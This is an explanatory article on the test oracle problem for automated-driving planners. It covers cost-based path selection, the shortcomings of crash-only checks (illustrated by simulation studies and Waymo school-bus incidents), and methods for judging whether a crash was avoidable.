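# The test oracle problem for automated driving: why crash checks fall short and how driving metrics are used instead

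## What does a planner do, and what does a test of it need?

A software test needs a test oracle, which is a way to tell a right result from a wrong one. The oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding what the right result is. In automated driving, this problem is acute for the planner, the software that chooses where the vehicle goes in the next few seconds and how fast. A planner outputs a path, which is a sequence of timed positions, directions, speeds and accelerations (many papers say "trajectory"). For most traffic situations, nobody can write down the one path that the planner should have produced. Engineers therefore judge planners indirectly, often by numbers computed from the path, such as the smallest distance between the vehicle and anything else on the road.

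### From sensors to steering

Suppose a vehicle driving along a city street at 40 km/h comes up behind a cyclist. Testers call this vehicle the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other traffic. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical system, in which cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supply the raw data. A perception module uses these data to locate the ego vehicle and the lanes, and to detect the cyclist 20 metres ahead.

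The next step is prediction, which estimates where the cyclist will be over the following seconds, for example straight on along the kerb at 15 km/h. Tang and colleagues count prediction as part of planning, while Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, make it a separate module, but the steps come in the same order either way. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists the planning module's inputs as the predicted movements of other road users, the ego vehicle's position, and map data.

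Planning also has layers. Route planning uses standard shortest-path algorithms to choose the streets. Behaviour planning chooses a manoeuvre, such as following the cyclist or changing lanes, and motion planning turns that manoeuvre into exact positions and speeds. Here, "planner" means the software for behaviour and motion planning only.

Last, a control module converts the planned path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The vehicle does not follow the plan perfectly, and some developers allow for that when they build the planner. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry to a driving challenge, describes a planner trained on data from simulations of how the controller would drive each candidate path over four seconds.

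This division into modules dominated the field for more than two decades. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a decisive shift in 2024 and 2025, when companies moved to end-to-end systems, in which one jointly trained neural network does everything from processing sensor data to driving. Their main example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024. Engineers can mostly still test the planning in these systems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that paths have become the dominant output in end-to-end research, partly because engineers can check a path for collisions, comfort and departures from the road before the vehicle drives it. A bare steering command is much harder to check because its effect depends on the vehicle's state and the controller.

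### How a planner picks a path

Many planners list options and score them. *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2019) describes one from an industrial partner. At every timestep, the planner lists short-term paths from the front of the ego vehicle to a grid of points ahead, computes a cost for each, and picks the path with the lowest cost. The cost reflects safety (no collisions, and enough distance), the vehicle's limits (no steering it cannot perform), traffic rules, and passenger comfort.

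In its simplest form such a cost function is a weighted sum:

cost = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + … + wₖ × fₖ

Each f is a number that measures one concern for the candidate path, for instance its hardest braking. Each w is a weight that sets how much that concern counts relative to the others. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) gives a more general form with two parts. One part depends only on the start and end of the path, so it can favour finishing in the correct lane. The other is an integral over the whole duration, so a rough ride at any point adds to it.

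Cost terms vary between planners. In *QuAD* (2024), jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), driving over solid lane boundaries and speeding all raise the cost, distance travelled lowers it, and the weights are learned in training. The planner in *Barrier-Enhanced Parallel Homotopic Trajectory Optimization for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2024) has five terms, one of which favours keeping the previously chosen target lane. Without a term like this, a vehicle could keep switching its target between two lanes whose costs are nearly equal.

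Planners that use neural networks still rank candidates and take the top one, but they can consider many more of them. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) combines 1,024 routes through space with 256 speed profiles to make 262,144 candidates, 32 times the 8,192 commonly used by earlier planners of this type. It filters them to 400 before fine scoring. The *AXE* planner starts with 8,192 candidates, keeps the best 256 after a coarse round, and then selects the one that scores highest. Here a network predicts the scores, and a higher score is better, whereas a lower cost is better.

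An invented example shows how much a planner's choice depends on the weights. The planner behind the cyclist uses only two measures: how many metres the gap to the cyclist falls short of 1.5 metres, and how many seconds the ego vehicle loses. The weight on lost time stays at 1 per second, while the weight on the shortfall is 1, 3 or 5 per metre.

| Candidate path | Gap shortfall | Time lost | Cost at gap weight 1 | Cost at gap weight 3 | Cost at gap weight 5 |
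|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at once, close to the cyclist | 1.0 m | 0.5 s | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Slow down, then pass with more room | 0.4 m | 1.5 s | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Stay behind until the road is clear | 0 m | 3.0 s | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At a gap weight of 1, the planner squeezes past. At 3 it slows down and then passes, and at 5 it waits. The first two candidates score equally when the weight is about 1.67, and the last two when it is 3.75. Adjusting the weight between those values doesn't change what the planner does in this situation.

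Some weights don't affect the decision here, whatever their value. Suppose the planner also adds a fixed penalty to any path that breaks the speed limit. The penalty never applies if all three candidates keep to the limit, and if all three break it, each cost rises by the same amount and their order doesn't change. Laurent and colleagues state the general rule that changing a weight can alter the decision only if it changes the candidates' costs by different amounts.

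The arithmetic doesn't determine which gap weight is right. The designers of the industrial planner set the weights in advance, calibrating them until they were satisfied, so the weights reflect the designers' judgement about driving.

### Scenario, simulation and path

Most of the research that Tang and colleagues survey relies on simulators because tests on real roads are expensive. The input to a simulated test is a scenario, which consists of a road layout, the starting state of the ego vehicle, and the other road users with their movements. Laurent and colleagues use a more detailed scenario with a map, the ego vehicle's initial position, speed, acceleration and direction, a destination, a time limit, and sets of static and moving objects. Each object has a position and a size, and moving objects also have a speed, an acceleration and a direction.

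The simulator runs the planner in the scenario until time is up and records the path that the ego vehicle drives. Each entry holds a time, a location, a direction, a speed and an acceleration. Seen from outside, the planner is a function that maps a scenario to a path, or PP(s) = p in the notation of Laurent and colleagues. The path results from many short-term decisions, each of which changes the circumstances of the next. If the ego vehicle slows down behind the cyclist in one second, it faces a different problem in the next than if it had kept its speed.

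A test with this property is a closed-loop test, in which the planner's choices move the vehicle and so change what happens next. An open-loop test only compares the plan with a recording, usually of a human driver, and the recording stays the same however bad the plan is. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that open-loop tests are easy to repeat and to run in large numbers, but such tests cannot show whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes. Closed-loop tests can, but they need more computation and use a simulator that differs from the real world.

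Even in a closed loop, other traffic may not react to the ego vehicle. In the simulator that Laurent and colleagues used, the movements of other objects depend only on the initial conditions, so a simulated cyclist would keep riding straight as the ego vehicle crowded in. More advanced simulators let other road users react. Both kinds produce a path for the ego vehicle but don't evaluate it.

### What a test oracle is

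A program that sorts a list of numbers has a test oracle that is easy to run and never wrong. For the input 7, 2, 5, the right output is 2, 5, 7. A tester can check the output for a list of a million entries almost as easily, by confirming that no entry is smaller than the one before it and that the output contains exactly the same entries as the input.

A search engine's output is harder to check. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022) lists search engines, compilers and simulators among the programs for which an oracle may not exist or may not be practical. If a search for "bicycle repair" returns forty pages, a tester has no list of the correct forty to compare them with. Making one would mean reading everything the engine has indexed, and two careful readers would probably produce different lists.

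A tester can recognize some wrong outputs without knowing the right one. Michael Bolton, writing on the software testing site DevelopSense, gives the example of the cosine function. Its values lie between −1 and 1, so a tester who doesn't know the cosine of 72 can still reject an output of 4.2.

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In a 1981 text that Bolton quotes, Howden describes it as an external mechanism for checking whether output is correct, which could be a table, hand-calculated values, simulated results, or even an informal description of the design. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker wrote a paper on "non-testable" programs, which people write to find an answer they do not yet have. Davis and Weyuker offered a partial remedy called the pseudo-oracle, in which a separate team writes a second program for the same task and the tester compares the two outputs.

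The literature had grown large by 2015, when Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, published a survey of it. They collected 694 publications from the years 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four groups:

- 317 on specified oracles, which judge the result against a formal specification
- 245 on derived oracles, which draw on other evidence, such as an earlier version of the program or a pseudo-oracle
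- 76 on implicit oracles, which catch faults that are obvious in nearly any program, such as a program crash
- 56 on what to do when no automatic oracle is available and a person has to judge

Barr and colleagues also formally define a test oracle as a function from a record of what the tester did and observed to true or false. The function can be partial, so it may return no verdict for some tests. They judge an oracle against the ground truth, an imagined oracle that always gives the right answer and that almost nobody has in practice. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. They note that, in general, an oracle cannot be both.

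Each property rules out one kind of mistake. Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these the miss and the false alarm. In driving, a miss (false acceptance) means passing bad driving, and a false alarm (false rejection) means failing driving that could not reasonably have been better. Kaner concludes that an oracle is a tool that helps a tester decide but sometimes points to the wrong decision. Bolton drops correctness from the definition because a result is correct only relative to some model or theory. Bolton's weaker definition, that an oracle is a means of recognising a problem, suits driving rather well.

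### What to compare a path with

Part of a planner is as easy to test as a sorting program, because a tester can recompute the costs and check that the planner chose the lowest-cost candidate. But the planner with gap weight 1 drives past the cyclist at a distance of half a metre, the planner with gap weight 5 waits, and both pass this check. The check shows that the code follows the cost function, but not whether the cost function prescribes good driving, which is what people on the road care about.

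The usual kinds of oracle all have problems when applied to a planner. A specified oracle would need a definition of a valid path, and Laurent and colleagues report that no comprehensive one exists. They also reject collisions as an implicit oracle, the equivalent of a program crash, because bad driving does not always cause a collision and one can happen despite good driving. A second planner could serve as a pseudo-oracle, but if one planner passes a cyclist and the other waits, the disagreement does not show that either is wrong.

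A human driver's path in the same situation seems a more promising standard, and open-loop tests depend on it. Guan and colleagues object that a recorded path is one driver's response to one course of events, not a universal optimum. When turning across oncoming traffic, a driver may wait, creep forward or go, depending on subtle cues from other road users. A test that measures distance from the recorded path penalizes two of these choices even when all three are acceptable. Also, once the ego vehicle has strayed a little from the recorded path, the rest of that path may no longer be possible or desirable.

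A tester can have a complete record of what the ego vehicle did, to the centimetre, and still have no authoritative reference to judge it against. The path could be compared with a fixed standard, another path through the same scenario, or a pass mark that somebody has to choose for a measured quantity, such as the distance to the cyclist.

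## Why can a crash check not tell good driving from bad?

The simplest fixed standard for a path is that the ego vehicle should not hit anything. A crash check uses only this standard, so it fails every run with a collision and passes all others. Laurent and colleagues reject this check because a driver can drive badly without crashing, or make the best possible decision and still crash.

Overtaking on a blind bend is bad driving, but it usually doesn't cause a crash. A car that is driven well can also crash. This could happen in one of the ten scenarios in Laurent and colleagues' test suite, where the ego vehicle turns right at a crossing and immediately meets a vehicle driving against the flow of traffic in its lane.

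In Barr and colleagues' terms, a crash check is therefore neither sound nor complete. A tester also needs to know how often it makes each kind of mistake. Laurent and colleagues give no figures for this, but later studies do, mostly for false rejections.

### Passing by luck

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) shows with a short calculation how easily a careless vehicle can pass a crash check. The ego vehicle is merging from a side road onto a main road, where an approaching vehicle has priority. A competent driver would watch the other vehicle and adjust speed to merge before or after it. This ego vehicle ignores it, and both vehicles keep a constant speed.

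Let xₑ and xₐ be the distances of the ego vehicle and the arriving vehicle from the merge point, and vₑ and vₐ their speeds. They can collide only if both are in a critical zone at the same time, which extends a distance d before and after the merge point. The ego vehicle is in this zone from time (xₑ − d)/vₑ to time (xₑ + d)/vₑ, and the same formula with xₐ and vₐ gives the times for the other vehicle. The two periods overlap only if

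|xₑ/vₑ − xₐ/vₐ| ≤ d/vₑ + d/vₐ

The left side is the difference between the times at which the two vehicles reach the merge point. If their speeds are equal, the speed cancels out and the condition becomes

|xₑ − xₐ| ≤ 2d

With d = 5 metres, the vehicles can collide only if their starting distances differ by 10 metres or less. Otherwise, the careless vehicle passes the crash check.

Suppose the ego vehicle starts 100 metres from the merge point and a tester places the other vehicle at random between 0 and 200 metres away. Only starts between 90 and 110 metres can lead to a collision, which is a tenth of the range. A vehicle that ignores traffic on the main road therefore passes at least nine in ten of these tests. Some of these passes are near misses. If both vehicles travel at 72 km/h and the other one starts at 111 metres, it reaches the merge point about half a second after the ego vehicle,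 but the crash check gives the same result as it would for an empty road.

Li and colleagues call a scenario irrelevant if the ego vehicle can pass it without changing its initial speed. They want testers to use scenarios in which a vehicle that does not react will fail. They also object to safety figures based on incidents per distance driven, because a vehicle can follow another one along a motorway for hours using one simple rule. The objection is a little harsh, because real traffic contains conflicts in the proportion that passengers will meet. But crashes are so rare that measuring safety this way requires impractical distances. Li and colleagues cite a 2016 calculation by Kalra and Paddock that demonstrating safety statistically would take more than 11 billion miles of driving.

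A vehicle can also pass a stricter oracle by luck. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tested four autopilots, meaning complete driving software, including the planner. A run passed only if the vehicle avoided collisions and obeyed certain traffic rules. One autopilot, InterFuser, crossed junctions with changing traffic lights safely in 28 of 30 test cases. On closer inspection, the researchers found that it also crossed when the light was red. Its good results may simply have come from ignoring red lights.

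### Passing by standing still

A parked vehicle rarely hits anything, so it passes a crash check almost every time. Real planners do something similar. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested lane changes with Autoware, an open-source autopilot, while another vehicle approached in the target lane at 22.2 m/s (80 km/h). Autoware stayed in its own lane in every configuration they tried.

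The researchers traced this to two design choices. At speed, Autoware changes lanes at such a shallow angle that it would hit a vehicle standing 54 metres ahead in its own lane. It steers more sharply if it first slows to a stop, but then it demands a very large gap. It calculates the safe distance to the approaching vehicle, in metres, as

3vₐ + vₐ²/2 − vₑ²/2

With vₐ = 22.2 and vₑ = 0, this comes to 313 metres, and the largest distance in the tests was 320.

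MILE, one of the four autopilots in the 2025 evaluation, never managed to overtake a stationary vehicle, whether it was 10 or 100 metres ahead, and could not make a planned lane change even with no other vehicle present. Neither autopilot crashed in these lane-change tests, so a crash check would have marked every test as passed.

Driving less also means fewer chances to crash. In Longest6, a set of 36 simulated routes, the autopilot LMDrive had only three crashes with vehicles or pedestrians, the fewest of the four. It also completed only 24% of its routes on average, while the others completed 80% or more. (LMDrive was hardly cautious: it often left the road or hit fixed objects.)

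### Robotaxis and school buses

Bad driving without a crash is also well documented on public roads. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped, because children may be crossing. In late 2025 the school district in Austin reported 19 cases in which robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had passed such buses "illegally and dangerously", according to Michigan Public (2025). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one of these cases, in which a robotaxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

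A later case shows how this can happen. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described it in preliminary findings titled *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop.

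Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo vehicle sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. No crash occurred, according to the NTSB.

A crash check would pass this run, and Waymo has defended itself with much the same argument. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses*, the company said "There have been no collisions in the events in question" and was confident that it performs better around school buses than human drivers do. The January case does not refute that comparison, since the other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars. But driving past a bus while children board is still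 bad driving, even if other people do it too.

The case shows that a complete driving system can do something illegal and dangerous without adding to a crash count. It is not a clean test of a planner, because the vehicle did stop and then moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its account in March 2026.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation in October 2025 without waiting for a collision. In December, Waymo announced a software recall of 3,067 vehicles. It said it had already made sufficient fixes, and it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

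More incidents followed, including one on 25 March 2026 that the NTSB added to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA said most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

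Waymo reported no collisions in its school-bus recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. An agency that judged driving by crashes alone would have found nothing to investigate in those runs. It would have acted instead on a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries (Education Week, 2026). A crash check passes all the school-bus runs and fails the Santa Monica run, whether or not the vehicle there could have done anything better.

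### Crashes that other vehicles cause

Failing a run is only fair if the ego vehicle could have done better. Suppose it is travelling at 72 km/h on a main road when a car runs a stop sign and halts across the lane 15 metres ahead, with no room to swerve. Even braking hard, at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 25 metres to stop. A crash check fails a planner that brakes at once and hits the car at about 46 km/h, just as it fails one that does nothing and hits the car at 72 km/h, with two and a half times the energy.

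Simulated tests produce many such crashes. Testing tools often search for failures by changing how the other vehicles move, and a vehicle with a fixed script will follow it even into the side of the ego vehicle. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li et al.) collects counts from studies in which researchers reviewed the crashes and decided who was to blame.

In *DiaVio*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) did this by hand for AV-Fuzzer, a tool whose simulated traffic responds to the ego vehicle. In *TM-fuzzer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined crashes from DriveFuzz, where the other vehicles follow set paths. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2023) report on a method that starts the other vehicles at random and moves them at constant speed. The count for the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that scores autopilots in the CARLA simulator, comes from Li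 and colleagues' own evaluation of the four autopilots. It covers only ordinary traffic situations, not deliberately hazardous ones such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

| Tests | How other vehicles move | Who assigned blame | Crashes | Caused by other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | Respond to the ego vehicle | Lu and colleagues | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | Follow set paths | Lin and colleagues | 31 | 10 (32%) |
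| CARLA Leaderboard | CARLA's built-in autopilot drives them | Li and colleagues | 104 | 25 (24%) |
| Random starts | Keep a constant speed | Huai and colleagues | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |

These figures do not give a general error rate for the crash check, because the share depends heavily on how a tool generates traffic and DriveFuzz contributes only 31 crashes. But they show that a crash count means little until someone has examined the crashes. A developer who treated every AV-Fuzzer crash as a planner fault would be wrong in about four of five cases.

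A good driver avoids many crashes that would have been somebody else's fault, so a driver who is not to blame for a crash may still have been able to avoid it. In Longest6, MILE crashed in 55 of 116 test cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist crossed the road. Li and colleagues point out that such crashes are hard to avoid completely, because the simulated pedestrians and cyclists kept a constant speed and could run into the side of the vehicle. Yet InterFuser crashed in only four of these cases and Transfuser, the remaining autopilot, in two, so better driving would probably have prevented most of MILE's crashes. Counting crashes by blame may therefore overstate false rejections. Deciding which crashes were avoidable requires another standard, such as a reference driver.

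Treating all crashes alike can also distort comparisons between autopilots. The Leaderboard score does not account for who caused a crash. Transfuser came second of the four overall, although it caused the most crashes in ordinary situations. Fifteen of these happened on the Longest6 routes while it was following another vehicle. No other autopilot caused more than three crashes in that situation on those routes.

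### What a crash count hides

Many crashes may come from a few faults. DoppelTest, developed by Huai and colleagues, avoids scripted traffic by having the autopilot under test drive every vehicle, starting from a standstill. It generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in a crash. Li and colleagues examined these crashes in 2024 and found only four distinct cases. The other 48 were repeats that differed only in objects irrelevant to how the ego vehicle should drive. A tool that found ten crashes with ten different causes would give developers more information, even though its crash count would be about a fifth as high.

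The CARLA Leaderboard can count one collision more than once if two vehicles stay in contact for a long time. Li and colleagues removed these duplicates before assigning blame.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares the tools EVITA and DoppelTest by the number of unique collisions they find, and by where the vehicles hit each other, at what angle and at what relative speed. EVITA found more collisions and more varied ones. With both tools, most impacts were at around 10 or 20 km/h, which a count of crashes would not show.

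A yes/no result also doesn't show how close a run came to the opposite result. In one example from the 2024 tests of Autoware, the ego vehicle approached a merge at 10 m/s, with a stationary vehicle 40 metres beyond the merge point. Autoware waited safely when the vehicle on the main road started 85 metres from the merge point, and merged safely when that vehicle started 105 metres away. At the distances tested between 90 and 100 metres, Autoware stopped at the merge point, and the other vehicle didn't have enough room to brake and hit its side.

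A tester who tried only 85 and 105 metres would see two passes and no sign of the crashes between them. The distance between the vehicles might have warned the tester, or at least given them a reason to try 95. This matters even more for an automated search, which has to choose what to try next. If a hundred runs all end without a crash, the crash check gives the search no basis for choosing which run to start from.

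### Why testers still use it

Despite these faults, the crash check is hard to match for objectivity and ease of use. Two testers will usually agree on whether the vehicle hit something, even if they disagree about almost everything else in the run. *SimADFuzz* (2024) describes another tool that searches for failures. The tool uses CARLA's built-in collision sensor, so a tester needs no model of good driving and no pass mark.

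Crashes injure and kill people, and preventing them is a large part of why anyone tests a planner. *SimADFuzz* lists collisions among the most fundamental violations that a driving system must avoid. A metric such as minimum distance can only suggest that a run was dangerous. Even Li and colleagues, who severely criticize current testing methods, stress the difference between an observed violation and a risk inferred from a metric.

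The blame counts support this defence up to a point. Of the 104 Leaderboard crashes in ordinary situations, 79 were the ego vehicle's responsibility, and even AV-Fuzzer produced 41 crashes that Lu and colleagues did not blame on other vehicles. Each crash is worth investigating, so the check is useful as an alarm, which fits Bolton's view of an oracle as a means of recognising a problem. The check is more informative if the tester first confirms that the scenario has a safe way out, because a crash is then evidence against the autopilot. A pass is less informative, since the vehicle may have been lucky or may hardly have moved.

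The usual remedy is to add more checks. *SimADFuzz* also checks for speeding, running red lights and getting stuck, which would catch some of the bad driving that a crash check misses. But someone has to choose how long the vehicle can speed or stand still before the run fails. The stuck check can also raise a false alarm when the vehicle is in a traffic jam.

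## How can a tester tell whether a crash was avoidable?

To call a crash avoidable, a tester has to name something that would have prevented it. Researchers have used a different setting of the same planner, a path the vehicle could physically have driven, or a reference driver (a model of how a competent driver would respond). Some benchmarks instead assign blame based on the vehicles' positions at impact.

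A tester can show that a crash was avoidable, at least in the simulator, by finding one alternative way of driving that prevents it. If a hundred alternatives all end in a crash, that is much weaker evidence that the crash was unavoidable, because the next one might have worked.

### Another setting of the same planner

In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) tested an industrial partner's cost-based planner. They defined a crash as avoidable if the same planner with different weights gets through the same scenario without crashing. This definition requires no knowledge of driving. For example, suppose the planner squeezes past a cyclist and clips the handlebar when its gap weight is 1. If it waits and doesn't crash when the weight is 5, the crash was avoidable.

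In industry, testers usually search in two steps, first for a crash and then for weights that prevent it. Calò and colleagues found that the first step can produce crashes so severe that no weights would prevent them. Searching for the crash and the weights at the same time found more avoidable crashes, even where the two-step search had found none.

Calò, Liu and colleagues, in *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, describe how the combined search works. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of candidate solutions and makes new ones by mixing and altering the best. Each candidate consists of a scenario and a set of alternative weights, and the search has two objectives:

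- make the difference in danger between the run with the original weights and the run with the alternative weights as large as possible
- make the difference between the two sets of weights as small as possible

The first objective favours scenarios that are dangerous for the original planner but not for the altered one. If every setting leads to a bad crash, the difference in danger is small and the search moves on to other scenarios. The second objective keeps the altered planner close to the original, which the engineers calibrated. Without it, the search could select a planner that prevents nearly any crash by hardly moving the car.

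Weights found this way can overfit, preventing one crash but not others. A small change in a weight may prevent a crash by luck, just because the vehicle arrives half a second later and misses the other car. In a follow-up, also from 2020, the group therefore searched for one set of weights that prevents several crashes. Such a set is better evidence that the original weights were flawed.

Changing the planner's weights to avoid one crash can still make it worse elsewhere. Laurent and colleagues studied a similar planner, in which four of the six weights affect more than one of safety, comfort, traffic rules and the vehicle's limits. Calò and colleagues concluded that no configuration is best, and members of the group later built a version of the planner that changes its weights as it drives.

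Tran, Riviere and colleagues, in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, raise two objections to the definition. First, it assumes that a crash comes from poor settings of an otherwise correct system, when the fault may lie in the planner's logic, or in perception or control. Second, it depends on the design of one planner, so it can't be used to compare different systems. If a planner had no adjustable settings, none of its crashes would count as avoidable, however badly it drove.

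### Rewinding the last two seconds

An experiment in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) gives an idea of how much this definition misses. In both scenes, the ego vehicle drives straight through a junction without traffic lights, behind another car. In one, an oncoming car turns across the ego vehicle's path, and in the other, a car comes from the side. The planner controls only speed and slows down for vehicles in a fan-shaped area ahead.

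After a crash, the simulator goes back two seconds and the researchers try up to 100 other combinations of three planner settings. If none prevents the crash, a "greedy-safe" driver takes over. At each step, it samples 30 possible actions and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk of a later crash. The other vehicles can respond to the change because the simulator runs their driving software again instead of replaying their recorded movements.

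The researchers ran 15,000 simulations for each row of the table. "Similar" and "diverse" describe how much the other vehicles' driving styles varied.

| Scene | Other vehicles | Crashes | Another setting prevents it | Only the safe driver prevents it | Neither prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns | Diverse | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
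| Car from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car from the side | Diverse | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Across all four rows, another setting prevented 241 of 511 crashes. The safe driver prevented 136 of the remaining 270, which a tester who tried only other settings would have called unavoidable. In some of the 134 crashes that neither prevented, another car left its course and drove aggressively at the ego vehicle. A better driver might have avoided some of the others, as the one in the experiment had learned its risk estimates from vehicles acting at random.

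A different setting that avoids the crash also suggests a repair. In one run, the car in front stopped suddenly at a corner. The ego vehicle braked, then accelerated again and hit it because the planner's area of attention was too narrow. Nishiyama and colleagues note that widening this area should prevent the crash but could change how the planner drives elsewhere.

The two-second rewind is an assumption too. The researchers took it from work on human reaction time, and did not want to go back further because the run might then turn out completely differently. But if a planner makes a crash inevitable three seconds before impact, this check classes the crash as unavoidable. Two seconds was also always enough time for the ego vehicle to stop in this experiment, because it drove at no more than 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s². A car braking from 72 km/h at 8 m/s² needs two and a half seconds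 to stop.

### Does a safe path exist?

In simple scenarios, a tester can calculate whether the ego vehicle had a safe option, without trying any alternatives. Li and colleagues do this for junctions and merges where the ego vehicle has to give way. Another car drives at the speed limit towards the conflict point, where the two routes meet. A third vehicle stands still on the ego vehicle's route beyond that point.

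This is deliberately the hardest version of the scenario. Any path that is safe here would also be safe if the approaching car were slower or farther away, or if the vehicle ahead were moving.

The ego vehicle has two safe options. It can stop before the conflict point, or it can go first, provided that it gets there before the other car and can then brake behind the stationary vehicle. Let xₑ be its distance from the conflict point and vₑ its speed, and let it accelerate at a and brake at b. The approaching car is xₐ away at speed vₐ, and the stationary vehicle is x_f beyond the conflict point. Stopping is possible if

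vₑ²/(2b) ≤ xₑ

To go first, the ego vehicle accelerates all the way to the conflict point. It arrives at a speed of v꜀ = √(vₑ² + 2axₑ) after (v꜀ − vₑ)/a seconds, so going first is safe if

(v꜀ − vₑ)/a ≤ xₐ/vₐ  and  v꜀²/(2b) ≤ x_f

(Li and colleagues give the conditions for any braking and acceleration behaviour, and the formulas here assume constant rates. The paper once prints the stopping condition with the inequality reversed, which would mean that a vehicle can stop only if it is too close to do so.)

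Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 metres from the conflict point, travelling at 5 m/s, and can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s². The other car approaches at 15 m/s. The ego vehicle needs 25/10 = 2.5 metres to stop, so it has plenty of room to wait. If it goes first, it reaches the conflict point after 2.62 seconds at 10.2 m/s. The other car covers 39.4 metres in that time, and the ego vehicle then needs 10.5 metres to stop behind the stationary vehicle.

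| Distance of the other car | Safe options, with at least 10.5 m free ahead |
|---|---|
| Less than about 39 m | Wait |
| About 39 to 60 m | Wait, or accelerate and go first |
| More than 60 m | Wait, accelerate, or simply keep driving at 5 m/s |

A pass in the last row proves nothing, because at a steady 5 m/s the ego vehicle reaches the conflict point in four seconds, before the other car can cover 60 metres. Accelerating to go first is unsafe if the ego vehicle has less than 10.5 metres free ahead, however far away the other car is.

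Any crash with the approaching car in this example was avoidable, since the ego vehicle could have waited. But if the test starts with the ego vehicle 2 metres from the conflict point, it cannot stop in time, and it can go first only if the other car is at least 5.6 metres away. If the other car is closer, no safe path exists, and failing the planner for a crash would be a false rejection.

But a planner that starts 20 metres away and does nothing is also 2 metres from the conflict point after 3.6 seconds. Whether its crash was avoidable depends on the moment from which the tester judges it. Li and colleagues judge from the beginning of the scenario, which holds the planner responsible for not acting sooner.

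When this approach was applied to eight autopilots, seven of them failed 47.5% to 71.5% of the test cases at junctions with yield signs, around the point where going first becomes possible. The autopilots often overestimated their chance of reaching the conflict point before the other car, and these failures are hard to excuse because waiting was safe.

The formulas give only approximate boundaries. When the other car is 39.4 metres away, the two vehicles reach the conflict point at the same moment, so a tester should add a margin for their length. The tester may also have to measure how hard a vehicle can brake or accelerate, because developers may not publish those figures. Li and colleagues recommend testing a range of distances around the calculated boundary.

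The calculation also covers only one conflict at a time. In busier traffic, finding a safe path can be as complex as designing an autopilot, and a program that finds no safe path may have missed one that exists. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues use a simulator instead. They generate a set of possible paths for a scenario and identify the safe ones that the vehicle could take from different starting times.

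A cruder check takes much less work. In *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026), a crash counts as avoidable if at any moment in its last two seconds the ego vehicle had 5 metres of room to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. The stopping distance is v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres, with no allowance for reaction time. The researchers call these values heuristic and treat the result as weak evidence.

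Taken literally, the rule also counts moments before the danger was visible. In the earlier example of a car that runs a stop sign and halts 15 metres ahead, the impact follows within a second. The lane was still clear two seconds before impact, so the rule wrongly labels the crash avoidable.

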